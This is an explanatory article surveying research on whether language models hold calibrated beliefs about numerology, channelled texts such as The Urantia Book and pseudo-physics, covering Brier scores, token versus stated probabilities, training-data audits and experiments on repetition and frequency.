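# How language models calibrate belief on esoteric and fringe texts

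## What would it mean for a model to be calibrated about numerology or channelled texts?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which their developers train on huge collections of web pages and books. The collections include numerology, scriptures that their authors attribute to spirits, and home-made theories of physics. Many of the people who wrote this material believe it. When a user asks an assistant about these subjects, the answer expresses some degree of confidence through a number, a choice of words or an unhedged tone.

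A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to claims match how often those claims are true. For example, about 20% of the claims it considers 20% likely are true. Most studies of calibration use questions with an answer key, such as trivia or school mathematics. Esoteric and fringe texts are writings whose central claims lack scientific support or cannot be tested scientifically. They seldom come with an answer key, and some of their claims could never have one.

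### The texts

Numerology attaches mystical meaning to numbers, and to names converted into numbers. In the modern Pythagorean system, each letter has a value from 1 to 9. A practitioner adds the values of the letters in a name, then adds the digits of the total until one digit remains. MARK gives 4 + 1 + 9 + 2 = 16, then 1 + 6 = 7, which stands for introspection.

A channelled text is one whose author says that a spirit, deity or other non-physical being dictated it. *The Urantia Book*, published in Chicago in 1955, is about 2,000 pages long and names celestial beings as its authors. According to the book, every person receives a "Thought Adjuster", a fragment of God's spirit, at an average age of about five years and ten months.

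Pseudo-physics uses the vocabulary and form of physics without its evidence or derivations. One example is using the sum 4π³ + π² + π, which comes to 137.0363, to explain the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The sum is close to the constant's measured inverse, 137.0360, but no theory leads to it, and the gap is thousands of times the measurement error.

### How a model arrives at an answer

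Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers run text through the model and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) classes this as distribution estimation, because the target is the frequency with which people write things. Truth matters only so far as it affects what people write, so a sentence by a convinced numerologist counts as much as one from a statistics textbook.

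Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, with the same penalty as before, and then usually with rewards based on human ratings or automatic checks. Each reward scores a single answer, so the average reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer. Developers counter this with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

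Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means changing the weights by training it further on chosen texts, such as the whole of *The Urantia Book*. Retrieval adds information without changing the weights. When a question arrives, a search program finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, the text that the model continues.

### What a sensible credence looks like

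The sentence "Seven is the number of introspection" may mean that numerologists assign introspection to 7, that people whose names reduce to 7 are more introspective than other people, or that the number has a spiritual essence which no measurement detects. The same credence, the probability a model assigns to a claim, can be sensible for one of these meanings and absurd for another.

Claims about what a tradition teaches can be checked against the tradition's own books. A model should give close to 100% to "this system assigns 7 to introspection", whether or not numerology works. It should be less sure where the sources differ. The letter K has the value 2 in the modern Pythagorean system and 10 in the table that Heinrich Cornelius Agrippa drew up in the sixteenth century, so a model should be well short of certain that "K has the value 2" when no system is named. A model can correctly report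 what a text says, with high confidence, without endorsing it, which would mean asserting the text's claims as true of the world or acting on them.

A researcher could test whether people called Mark are unusually introspective by giving several thousand people a personality questionnaire and comparing those whose names reduce to seven, as Mark does, with everyone else. Before any such test, a model should give the claim low credence, because comparable claims have rarely survived testing and there is no known way for the letters of a name to affect character. The credence should still be above zero, because names vary with birth year, class and language, so a weak statistical link could exist for reasons unrelated to numerology. The model should also revise its credence if good data became available.

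According to *The Urantia Book*, people are mostly unconscious of the Thought Adjuster's work and cannot tell its contribution from their own thinking, which rules out questionnaires and other obvious tests. A model's probability for this doctrine cannot be checked for calibration, because there will never be an outcome to compare it with. Weaker standards still apply: the probabilities of incompatible doctrines cannot add up to more than 1, and a detailed doctrine cannot be more probable than any one part of it. One can fairly argue on grounds of parsimony that so specific a story, with no evidence for its details, deserves a very low probability, but that argument depends on starting assumptions that no data set will settle. A good answer states the assumptions behind its probability, or gives no probability and explains that the claim cannot be tested.

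A single text can mix these kinds of claim. The idea that celestial beings composed *The Urantia Book* looks untestable, but comparison with older books has shown that the book repeats passages from many human authors, which counts against at least the simplest version of that idea.

It also shows why "fringe" doesn't mean "false". A model that gave every sentence in the book a 2% chance of being true would badly underrate what the book correctly took from those authors. The label describes a claim's standing among scientists, and a suspicious-looking method sometimes yields a sound result. Johann Balmer found his 1885 formula for the spectral lines of hydrogen by fitting numbers, with no more theoretical basis than the sum for 137. The formula also fitted lines he had not used, and in 1913 Niels Bohr's model of the atom explained it.

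### Calibration and the Brier score

When claims are testable, we can score a model's credences in them, usually with the Brier score. This is the average of (p − y)² over all the claims, where p is the model's credence in a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and a model that answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

Suppose that 2 of 100 fringe claims are true. A model that gives every claim a 2% probability is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for finding the two true claims because they get the same probability as the other 98. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is (2 × 0.98² + 98 × 0.02²) / 100 = 0.0196. A model that gives every claim a 10% probability overrates the claims fivefold, but its score is only 0.0064 worse, at (2 × 0.90² + 98 × 0.10²) / 100 = 0.0260.

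| Credence given to the 100 claims | Brier score | Calibrated? | Separates true from false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to each | 0.0196 | Yes | No |
| 10% to each | 0.0260 | No | No |
| 0% to each | 0.0200 | No | No |
| 90% to each | 0.7940 | No | No |
| 50% to four claims, among them the two true ones; 0% to the rest | 0.0100 | Yes | Partly |

In the uniform rows, the model gives every claim the same probability p. If a share b of the claims is true, the score equals b(1 − b) + (p − b)². The second term measures miscalibration, and squaring makes a small error tiny. Giving every claim 0% therefore scores within 0.0004 of perfect calibration. Heavy endorsement clearly raises the score, but when almost all the claims are false, the score barely distinguishes careful doubt from reflexive dismissal. An evaluator also has to check whether the model gives true claims higher probabilities than false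 ones.

The choice of claims matters just as much. If we add 100 ordinary facts from the same books to the list, 102 of the 200 items are true. A model that gives every item the same probability would then have to answer 51% instead of 2% to be calibrated, although nothing about numerology has changed.

### Three ways to read a credence

All of this takes the number p for granted. Researchers get it from the model's output probabilities, from a number the model states, or from its behaviour in a decision. (Some also look for a truth signal in the model's internal activations.)

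A researcher can estimate a model's confidence from output probabilities by asking whether a claim is true and reading off the probability of the token "Yes". *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes the problems with this method. The model could also agree with "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone understates its confidence. Adding up the probabilities of all the agreeing tokens is better, but some probability always goes to irrelevant words, so the totals for yes and no add up to less than 1. Dividing each total by their sum fixes that but discards "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. There is no obvious rule for combining 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

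The probabilities a model gives to its answers also depend on the temperature, T, which the user sets. The model computes a raw score x for each token and converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(x/T). If "True" scores 2 points above "False" and no other token is possible, "True" gets 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. Keeling and Street suggest that T = 1, the usual value in training, is the least arbitrary choice. Asking the question a hundred times and counting the answers has the same problem, because the answers are sampled from these probabilities.

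A stated number is easier to get, because the researcher only has to ask "How likely is it, in percent?" and record the reply. But the reply is a random draw from several the model could have given. A model can also learn from human text how a confident or modest person sounds, so the number may not reflect anything else the model does.

We can test a model's credence through its behaviour by giving it a choice whose best option depends on the probability of a claim. If acting on the claim gains r points when it is true and loses one point when it is false, the model should act only when its credence exceeds 1/(r + 1). At r = 9 the threshold is 10%. Suppose a model gives a numerological forecast a 2% probability, then advises a user to move a wedding because of it. The stated probability and the advice imply different credences, unless moving the wedding has almost no downside.

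Such mismatches occur in practice, though the evidence comes from other subjects. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that have just read that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. They repeat this probability correctly when asked, but the output probabilities from which they sample their tosses don't match it. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) finds that the choice probabilities a model states produce markedly different demand curves from those implied by the choices it makes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often describe their uncertainty accurately and then act as if errors carried no penalty, even when the penalties are severe.

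*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that doesn't assume what the model is trying to achieve. If a model's stated probability reflects all the relevant information it used in a case, then also knowing its decision shouldn't help predict the truth. On diagnostic tasks from four medical settings, knowing the decision did help, so the stated probabilities didn't reflect all of that information. The decisions added little for the strongest models.

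A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 16 differently worded prompts per case, with 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case, they inferred a single hidden number from some of the answers and checked whether it predicted the others. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, and one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models did worse, and they often needed a higher credence before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet. A current frontier model's stated probability is therefore a reasonable first estimate of its belief. This still has to be shown for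 fringe claims, where politeness or caution could make a model's words differ from its actions in ways that don't arise with kidney disease.

### The probability of a sentence and the probability of an event

Wagner and Abend raise a more fundamental objection to output probabilities than loose wording. They argue that the probability of a continuation in text differs from the probability of the event it describes, and that researchers often use one for the other without justification.

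Their example is a coin biased towards heads. A model that completes the sentence "The coin landed on" reproduces how often people write "heads", which includes any habit of mentioning heads first. A model that has to predict the toss should answer "heads" every time, because that gives the most correct predictions, so its output probability for heads goes to 100%. Neither probability measures the coin's bias. Text frequencies would equal event frequencies only if people reported events faithfully and in the proportions in which they happen. But people seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so language models lean towards describing bananas as green.

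Wagner and Abend argue that the share of people who hold a view is not an estimate of its truth, and that raw web text does not even measure that share properly, since some groups write far more than others. They use a survey in which about 10% of American adults answered that the Earth is flat. A model that matched the population would assert a flat Earth in one conversation out of ten, with full confidence each time. Numerology is an extreme case because people who think numbers carry fates write books about it, while most others write about something else. A high probability for "introspection" after "The number 7 signifies" is therefore excellent evidence about numerologists but almost no evidence about the number itself. Hu and colleagues note that GPT-4o, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, a preference people share. That frequency should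 not be read as a 60% credence that a fair draw would produce 7.

Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the probability of an event should ask the model to state it. They concede that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated, but argue that these errors come from faults in knowledge or reasoning, which better models can fix, whereas a token probability measures the wrong quantity to begin with.

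### Base models and the answer key

Some evidence seems to contradict them. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models, which have only been pretrained, are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers. For each question they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped the ones that meant the same, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. The model's confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. If a model is well calibrated, its most common answer should be right about 70% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Base models that answered directly nearly always came close to this match between confidence and accuracy. Size made little difference, and even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

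The proposed explanation is that the pretraining penalty discourages miscalibration. Suppose a model were 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60%. It could lower its penalty by shifting some probability away from the answers it rated most likely, and long training should already have made that simple correction. This explanation holds only if the model in effect has its distribution over answers before it produces the first word. That condition fails when a model reasons step by step, and base models that worked through mathematics problems this way were poorly calibrated.

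Some post-training also worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was markedly worse calibrated than the base model and the version trained on example answers. Assistants in general tended to be overconfident. Wagner and Abend would not call this a failure, since a system trained to give the best answer should put most of its probability on that answer. Either way, the output probabilities of a finished assistant are a poor guide to how likely it is to be right.

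The measurements used reference answers from TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions) and from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mathematics problems), none of which test fringe claims. The training penalty trains a model towards the answers in its text. Those answers are usually correct when most writers know the facts, as with the capital of France. But if believers wrote most of the text on a subject, the same penalty should produce a model that is calibrated about what believers answer, which would not show whether the claim about people called Mark is true. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test this extension to numerology, which is inferred from how the penalty works.

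### Whether models have beliefs at all

Some philosophers would reject the word "credence" here. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. On that view, an output of "2%" does not express a judgement, though they allow that people can use the outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. *The Polite Liar* (2025) also denies that models have beliefs, but still assesses whether the force of an assertion fits the evidence behind it. By contrast, *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) contends that the standard debunking arguments against attributing mental states to models beg the question, and that a modest attribution is defensible. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but find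 the evidence inconclusive.

Calibration can be measured without settling the dispute over what lies behind a model's stated probabilities. A user who reads "2%" beside a numerological claim needs to know how often such claims are true, and the Brier score needs only the stated probabilities and the outcomes. The dispute matters more for deciding what a credence belongs to. Smolin and Wilder had two models of different capability reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation in the replies came from which line of reasoning the model happened to produce. To that extent, a credence belongs to a model together with the text already in its prompt, which could be a patient's record or a page of numerology.

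## Does a claim that appears more often in training data become more credible to the model?

Most research on frequency has measured how well models recall claims, so whether repetition also makes a claim more credible to a model remains an open question. It could, because pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. Numerology would then be a serious problem, because the web seems to be full of it, but the main audits of training data give no figure for esoteric text.

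### How much esoteric text do models train on?

Developers take most of their training text from Common Crawl, an archive of more than 250 billion web pages. They rarely publish what they keep, but researchers can inspect a few open collections. One of the oldest is C4, a cleaned snapshot of Common Crawl. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4 contains more than 156 billion tokens from more than 365 million domains. Reporters at *The Washington Post* later audited C4 by website and first planned to categorise its 1,000 largest domains by hand. Those domains held only 8% of the tokens, the reporters explain in Storybench, a site about digital journalism. Numerology probably appears mainly on personal blogs and the sites of small shops, so a list of the biggest sites would probably miss most of it.

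Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic, using a small classifier trained to imitate a much larger model's labels. Religion, a category that includes spirituality, made up 4.8% of the text, slightly more than science and technology at 4.1%. None of the 24 topics is specific to the occult. Channelled texts probably count as religion, and home-made physics probably counts as science because the classifier sorts by subject, not quality. The 4.8% also includes every sermon and Bible commentary in the sample, so we can infer little from it about esoteric writing.

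Developers also filter this text before training. Wettig and colleagues measured how two popular filters change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu keeps the pages a small model rates most educational, and DCLM-fasttext favours text that resembles a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

| Share of the text, in percent | Cleaned crawl | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion, including spirituality | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.7 |
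| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles, such as Wikipedia | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |

The education filter increases the share of religious text by a factor of 1.7, so it doesn't necessarily remove spiritual writing. It increases the share of science text even more, so religion goes from slightly more text than science to about half as much. Whether the share of numerology text also rises is unknown.

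Removing duplicates can also make a claim's frequency in training data very different from its frequency on the web. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) started from 248.4 billion documents in 101 Common Crawl snapshots. Deleting exact copies left 91.7 billion, and deleting near-copies, non-English pages and low-quality pages left 23.6 billion. If a hundred sites post identical copies of a chapter from a channelled book, this procedure keeps one, but all hundred pages can survive if believers retell the chapter in their own words.

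Essential-Web would make it fairly easy to count documents in esoteric genres, because a classifier gave every document a subject code from a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System. Dewey's class 133 covers the occult, including astrology, numerology and communication with spirits. Hojel and colleagues used the codes to estimate that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl, but they report no figure for the occult.

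Even a tiny share could amount to a lot of text. If one token in 10,000 were esoteric (an invented figure), Essential-Web's 24 trillion tokens would include 2.4 billion esoteric ones. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) counted 3.6 billion tokens in all of English Wikipedia.

Books also bring fringe claims into training data. According to a 2023 article in *The Atlantic*, reprinted by the AI Incident Database, the popular training collection Books3 contained several works by Erich von Däniken, who argues that aliens built the pyramids, and 90 books by a pastor who believes that the Earth is young. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a 242-billion-token collection from Harvard Library. The library's older subject labels include Theosophy, a nineteenth-century occult movement, but the published topic scheme merges it with philosophy, psychology and religion.

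Researchers can also search open corpora for exact phrases. "Thought Adjuster" is distinctive enough to search for reasonably well, though the search would miss passages that use "Mystery Monitor", *The Urantia Book*'s other name for it. Searching for "Seth", the spirit in a well-known series of channelled books, would work badly because a son of Adam and many living people share the name. Gottesman and colleagues measured such false matches on Wikipedia. As they retrieved more passages, the share of correct matches fell to 84% when they searched for an entity's main name with exact capitalisation, and to 27% when they ignored capitals and added nicknames.

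None of these audits counts astrology, numerology, channelled books or fringe physics. Models are plausibly trained on billions of tokens of such text, but no measurement supports the claim that it makes up a large share of their training data.

### Who writes about a fringe claim

Text about numerology comes in several forms. Practice manuals give the meanings of the numbers as instructions, without arguing for them. Believers post about readings that came true, and shops sell name charts. Encyclopaedia entries attribute the meanings to numerologists, and sceptics state them in order to reject them. In the cleaned crawl, personal blogs and product pages together make up about a third of all text, and knowledge articles less than a twentieth. Nobody has shown that esoteric subjects follow this general pattern, but if they do, most pages about them are written from the believer's or the seller's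 side.

Counting how often a claim appears in training data does not distinguish texts that endorse it from texts that reject it. A sceptic who writes that "numerologists say 7 means introspection, and there is no evidence for it" puts the number and its meaning side by side, just as a numerology manual does. Training on the sceptic's article helps a model recall the claim, but the article also contains a reason to doubt it.

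Obscure claims often have no critics. Astrology has many, and some have tested it, but few people besides readers of *The Urantia Book* have heard its claim that Thought Adjusters arrive when a child is about five years and ten months old. A sceptic who rejects the whole book has no reason to dispute that figure in particular, so nearly every page that mentions it may present it as true, even if there are only a few hundred such pages. Famous claims are mentioned more often, but they are also disputed more. It is therefore hard to learn much from comparing famous claims with obscure ones, because frequency and one-sidedness change together. The next section covers experiments that can separate the two by setting contradictory accounts against each other in the training data.

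### Frequency and recall

There is strong evidence that models recall facts better when those facts appear more often in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from about 25% to above 55% as the count went from 10 to 10,000. This correlation could arise because frequent facts are also easier, so they retrained a smaller model without some of the relevant documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell.

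Kang and Choi (2023) studied a harmful effect of the same mechanism. The models they tested tended to answer with a word that often appears near the subject instead of the correct one. A model with this bias might name Toronto as the capital of Canada because people often write about the two together. The frequent pairing produces a false answer even though few writers ever made the false claim.

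Gottesman and colleagues tracked how language models learn and forget facts during training. They labelled the people, places and things mentioned in each passage of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and then trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on the passages. They also recorded the order of the passages, so they could look up which facts a model had been trained on between any two saved versions. Every 20,000 training steps, they tested a one-billion-parameter model on PopQA, a set of factual questions about entities of varying popularity. They counted a fact as learned if the model failed on it at one test and succeeded at the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happened.

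The model both learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. Over the whole run, it forgot about 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than 1,000 times between tests, and it learned about 8% of those that appeared ten times or fewer. It retained more facts in the last 20,000 steps than in any earlier stretch, although the training updates were smallest then. Frequency clearly affects what a model can recall at a given moment, but so do many other factors.

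The number of passages that mention the subject and the answer together predicted accuracy best, ahead of the number that mention either one alone and the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. The same pattern appeared in models trained on wider data. Larger models in the suite were more accurate than smaller ones on facts whose subject and answer occur together in at least 100 passages, but hardly more accurate on rarer facts. For facts with more than 1,000 such passages, correct answers were also more common when the passages named both the subject and the answer instead of using a pronoun or a description.

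None of these studies used esoteric texts. If their results carry over, a model should recall the numerological meaning of 7 easily, because manuals print it next to the number again and again. It should do worse on the age at which Thought Adjusters arrive, and worse still if the passages that give the age say "it" or "the Adjuster". These are predictions about reporting. Gottesman and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because it contains little contradictory information, and they scored a model by whether it completed a sentence with the right answer. With such data, nobody can tell a model that recalls a statement from one that also gives it high credence. (Frequent facts were harder to override with a contrary sentence in the prompt, which matters for retrieval.)

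### Facts that appear only once

A theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2024) describes what can happen with the rarest facts. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested it in practice. A hallucination here is a plausible but false statement that the model generates. Leaving out two terms that are negligible for large data sets, the theorem says:

share of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration

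If 30% of the facts in the training data appear exactly once and miscalibration is 10%, at least 20% of the statements the model generates will be false. To measure miscalibration here, we group the statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, then compare each group's total probability under the model with its total probability under the process that produced the training data.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training data gives an estimate of how much the data leaves out. A high share suggests that many true facts are missing, just as a bird-watcher who has seen many species only once probably has many more still to see. A well-calibrated model has to reserve some probability for those missing facts. But if the facts are arbitrary, like birthdays, nothing in the data shows which unseen statements are true. False candidates far outnumber true ones, so most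 of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods.

Miao and Kearns first tested how repetition in training data affects hallucination in simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained these models on lists that gave a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then fine-tuned language models on short biographies. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of the eight set-ups. The repetition made the models overconfident about facts they had seen, which left less probability for invented ones.

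For rarely discussed doctrines, "true" is most naturally read as "in the tradition's texts". If most details of a minor channelled text appear only once in the training data, a model should then tend to invent others that sound just as authentic. Asked when Thought Adjusters arrive, it might answer "at the age of seven", which suits the genre but is not in *The Urantia Book*. Deleting duplicates could make this worse, because a doctrine that appeared on ten identical pages may then appear only once. Nobody has tested this prediction on esoteric texts. It also may not hold for assistants, because the theorem covers statements that a model generates unprompted, and an assistant can answer "I don't know".

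The result has no direct bearing on whether the model believes the doctrines. The theorem assumes that the training data contain only true statements, which fails if the data include a channelled text and "true" means true of the world. A model could invent doctrines freely while giving every doctrine, whether found in the texts or invented, a near-zero probability of being true.

### Popular falsehoods

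The best-known evidence that models pick up false beliefs from their training data comes from TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The 38 categories include superstitions and the paranormal, so a small part of the test concerns esoteric and fringe claims. An answer counts as true only if it is literally true of the real world, so a statement that holds only within a belief system or tradition counts as false.

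The best model at the time, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, while people were truthful on 94%. Larger models generally did worse. For example, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters was 17% less truthful than a related model with 125 million. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions of similar form.

Larger models may learn popular falsehoods more thoroughly because they learn everything more thoroughly, but the benchmark gives only indirect evidence of this. Lin and colleagues did not measure how often each misconception appears in the training data. They also wrote many of the questions by looking for ones that GPT-3 got wrong, which puts that model at a disadvantage. An evasive or irrelevant answer counts as truthful if it contains nothing false, so a small model may pass a question about breaking a mirror only because it can't recall the superstition. Larger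 models could therefore score worse partly because they recall more of the misconceptions.

Later results suggest that a base model's answers are a poor guide to what the finished assistant will say. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5. After training with human feedback, it improved greatly, to about 60% on a multiple-choice version. This score can't be compared directly with GPT-3's 58%, which comes from a different task. The base model had probably already learned from its data which claims are myths, since human raters are unlikely to have corrected hundreds of misconceptions one by one. Post-training then probably made it answer accordingly instead of continuing the text as a typical web page would. Scores from newer models are harder to interpret because the questions and reference answers have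 been online since 2021.

### Repetition inside a prompt

Psychologists have long known that people rate a statement as more true if they have seen or heard it before, even without new evidence. They call this the illusory truth effect. It also occurs with conspiracy theories and with statements people know to be false. If models showed the same effect, that would seem to settle whether repetition in training data makes a claim more credible to them.

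In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) were the first to test a language model for the illusory truth effect. They wrote 100 new statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and collected 64 ratings from each of 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated by GPT-3. Each participant rated some statements for one quality, such as interest, and later rated a mixture of old and new statements. Both people and GPT-3 gave higher truth ratings to statements they had already rated for something else. Earlier exposure did not raise ratings of interest, sentiment or importance.

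Newer models don't all behave like this. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) tested four models with the same 100 statements. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts. One post appeared in every feed, and the other 15 appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings and compared the averages for repeated and unseen statements.

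| Change in rating after repetition | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma showed a large repetition effect that was strongest for truth ratings. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which looks like a general tendency to rate familiar statements higher. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly while its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings didn't change, and it rated repeated posts as less interesting.

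For three of the four models, repetition raised the truth ratings of doubtful statements most. Bouleimen and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's truth ratings. On Gemma's line at temperature 1, a statement rated 2 on average when unseen would rise to about 3.6 after repetition, while one rated 6 would rise only to 6.1. If the pattern held for fringe claims, which start with low ratings, they would gain more than ordinary facts. But the statements were mostly trivia, the models were all small, and the other posts in the feed accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the quality being rated and the choice of model together accounted for only 6.4%.

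Repetition in training affects a model differently from repetition in a prompt. When a post appears five times in a prompt, the model has all five copies in its context as it answers, and it can treat the repetition as a sign of importance or spam. Repetition in training changes the model's weights, usually with billions of other tokens between copies, and the model has no list of its training documents to consult.

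Repeated copies of a claim have less effect as the model gets better at predicting it. Under the pretraining penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token, a training step raises that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives "introspection" a probability of 1% after "The number 7 signifies", this factor is 0.99. Once the probability reaches 90%, the factor is 0.10, so further copies add little. The probability reflects only what numerologists write.

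Griffin and colleagues considered fine-tuning GPT-3 on the statements and then asking it for ratings, which would have been closer to training. They decided against it because it was more like asking people about facts they had learned at school than like the standard psychological experiment. The rejected experiment would have been more useful for studying how training frequency affects credence.

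### Isolating frequency

Models' treatment of religion counts against a simple rule that more text means more credence. Religion takes up slightly more of the cleaned web than science and technology do, yet *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a study of how models weigh spiritual and scientific testimony, found that its models give religious beliefs very low credence when asked directly. The finding concerns religion in general, not numerology or channelled texts, though religion is closer to them than trivia is. The low credence could come from pretraining text, which may have taught the models that people hold religious claims to different standards of evidence, or from post-training, which may have taught them how to answer. The study mentions both kinds of influence as possible reasons its models separate religious from scientific claims, but its data can't distinguish between them.

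An experiment could isolate the effect of frequency by assigning it at random. A researcher would invent a school of numerology with 400 doctrines that appear nowhere else, and put 100 of them in the training data once each, 100 ten times, 100 a hundred times and 100 a thousand times. Every passage would need its own wording, since exact copies mainly teach the model their wording. The passages would also have to express the same attitude toward the doctrines, come from the same kinds of source and be spread evenly over the training run. At 200 tokens each, the 111,100 passages would total about 22 million tokens, or 0.6% of the Wikipedia text that Gottesman and colleagues used.

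The researcher would then ask two questions about each doctrine. The first, "What does this school teach about the number 40?", tests recall. The second, "How likely is it that people born on the 40th day of the year are more patient than others?", tests credence without requiring recall, because it states the claim. If frequency raises only recall, answers to the first question will improve as doctrines become more common in the training data, while the probabilities given for the second stay the same. Asking both questions before and after post-training would show whether an assistant's scepticism hides a difference in the base model's credence.

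The main difficulty is the size of the model. The largest models in LMEnt answered only about 7% of the PopQA questions, and a model that weak can't give meaningful probabilities for unfamiliar claims. A more realistic plan would continue the pretraining of a capable open model on the modified data, though this would test only the last part of training. None of the experiments described above varied training frequency and then measured credence in a fringe claim. Kandpal and colleagues came closest with their retraining experiment, which changed the number of relevant documents but measured only whether the model could answer trivia questions.

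## What besides frequency decides which account a model favours?

If a training corpus contains a true and a false account of the same thing equally often, any preference in the trained model must come from something other than frequency. Experiments suggest two possible causes: how easily the model can predict the errors in the false account, and what kind of source each account seems to come from. Most of these experiments used arithmetic or invented biographies, and none trained a model on numerology or channelled texts.

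### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models, with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, from scratch on corpora containing both a correct and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x might be simplified to 2x + 15 in one text and 2x + 11 in another. The errors were random in some corpora and followed a single false rule in others, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

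Krestnikov measured how much of the probability went to the correct answer:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

The sum covers every wrong answer the error generator could have produced for that problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would give the correct answer a share of 50%, because half of the solutions were correct. A share above 50% therefore indicates a preference for the correct answer, but a lower one is ambiguous, because a model that hasn't learned the arithmetic also gives probability to wrong answers.

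The usual test compares the correct answer with only one wrong answer, which can be very misleading. Suppose a model gives half of its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half evenly over ten errors. The correct answer wins every comparison by a factor of ten, although the model is as likely to be wrong as right. The 86-million-parameter models in the experiment gave the correct answer the higher probability in 87.4% of pairs, but gave it only 59.0% of the total probability.

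That 59.0% is still a real preference, and models of the same size scored 59.4% on a second corpus with a different design. For smaller models, results differed between the two corpora. Models trained on the second showed a preference from 12 million parameters upwards, while on the first the share was below 50% for all three smaller models. The measure is unreliable for the smallest models. One with 3.5 million parameters gave correct answers a share of only 64% in a related test, even though its training data contained no errors.

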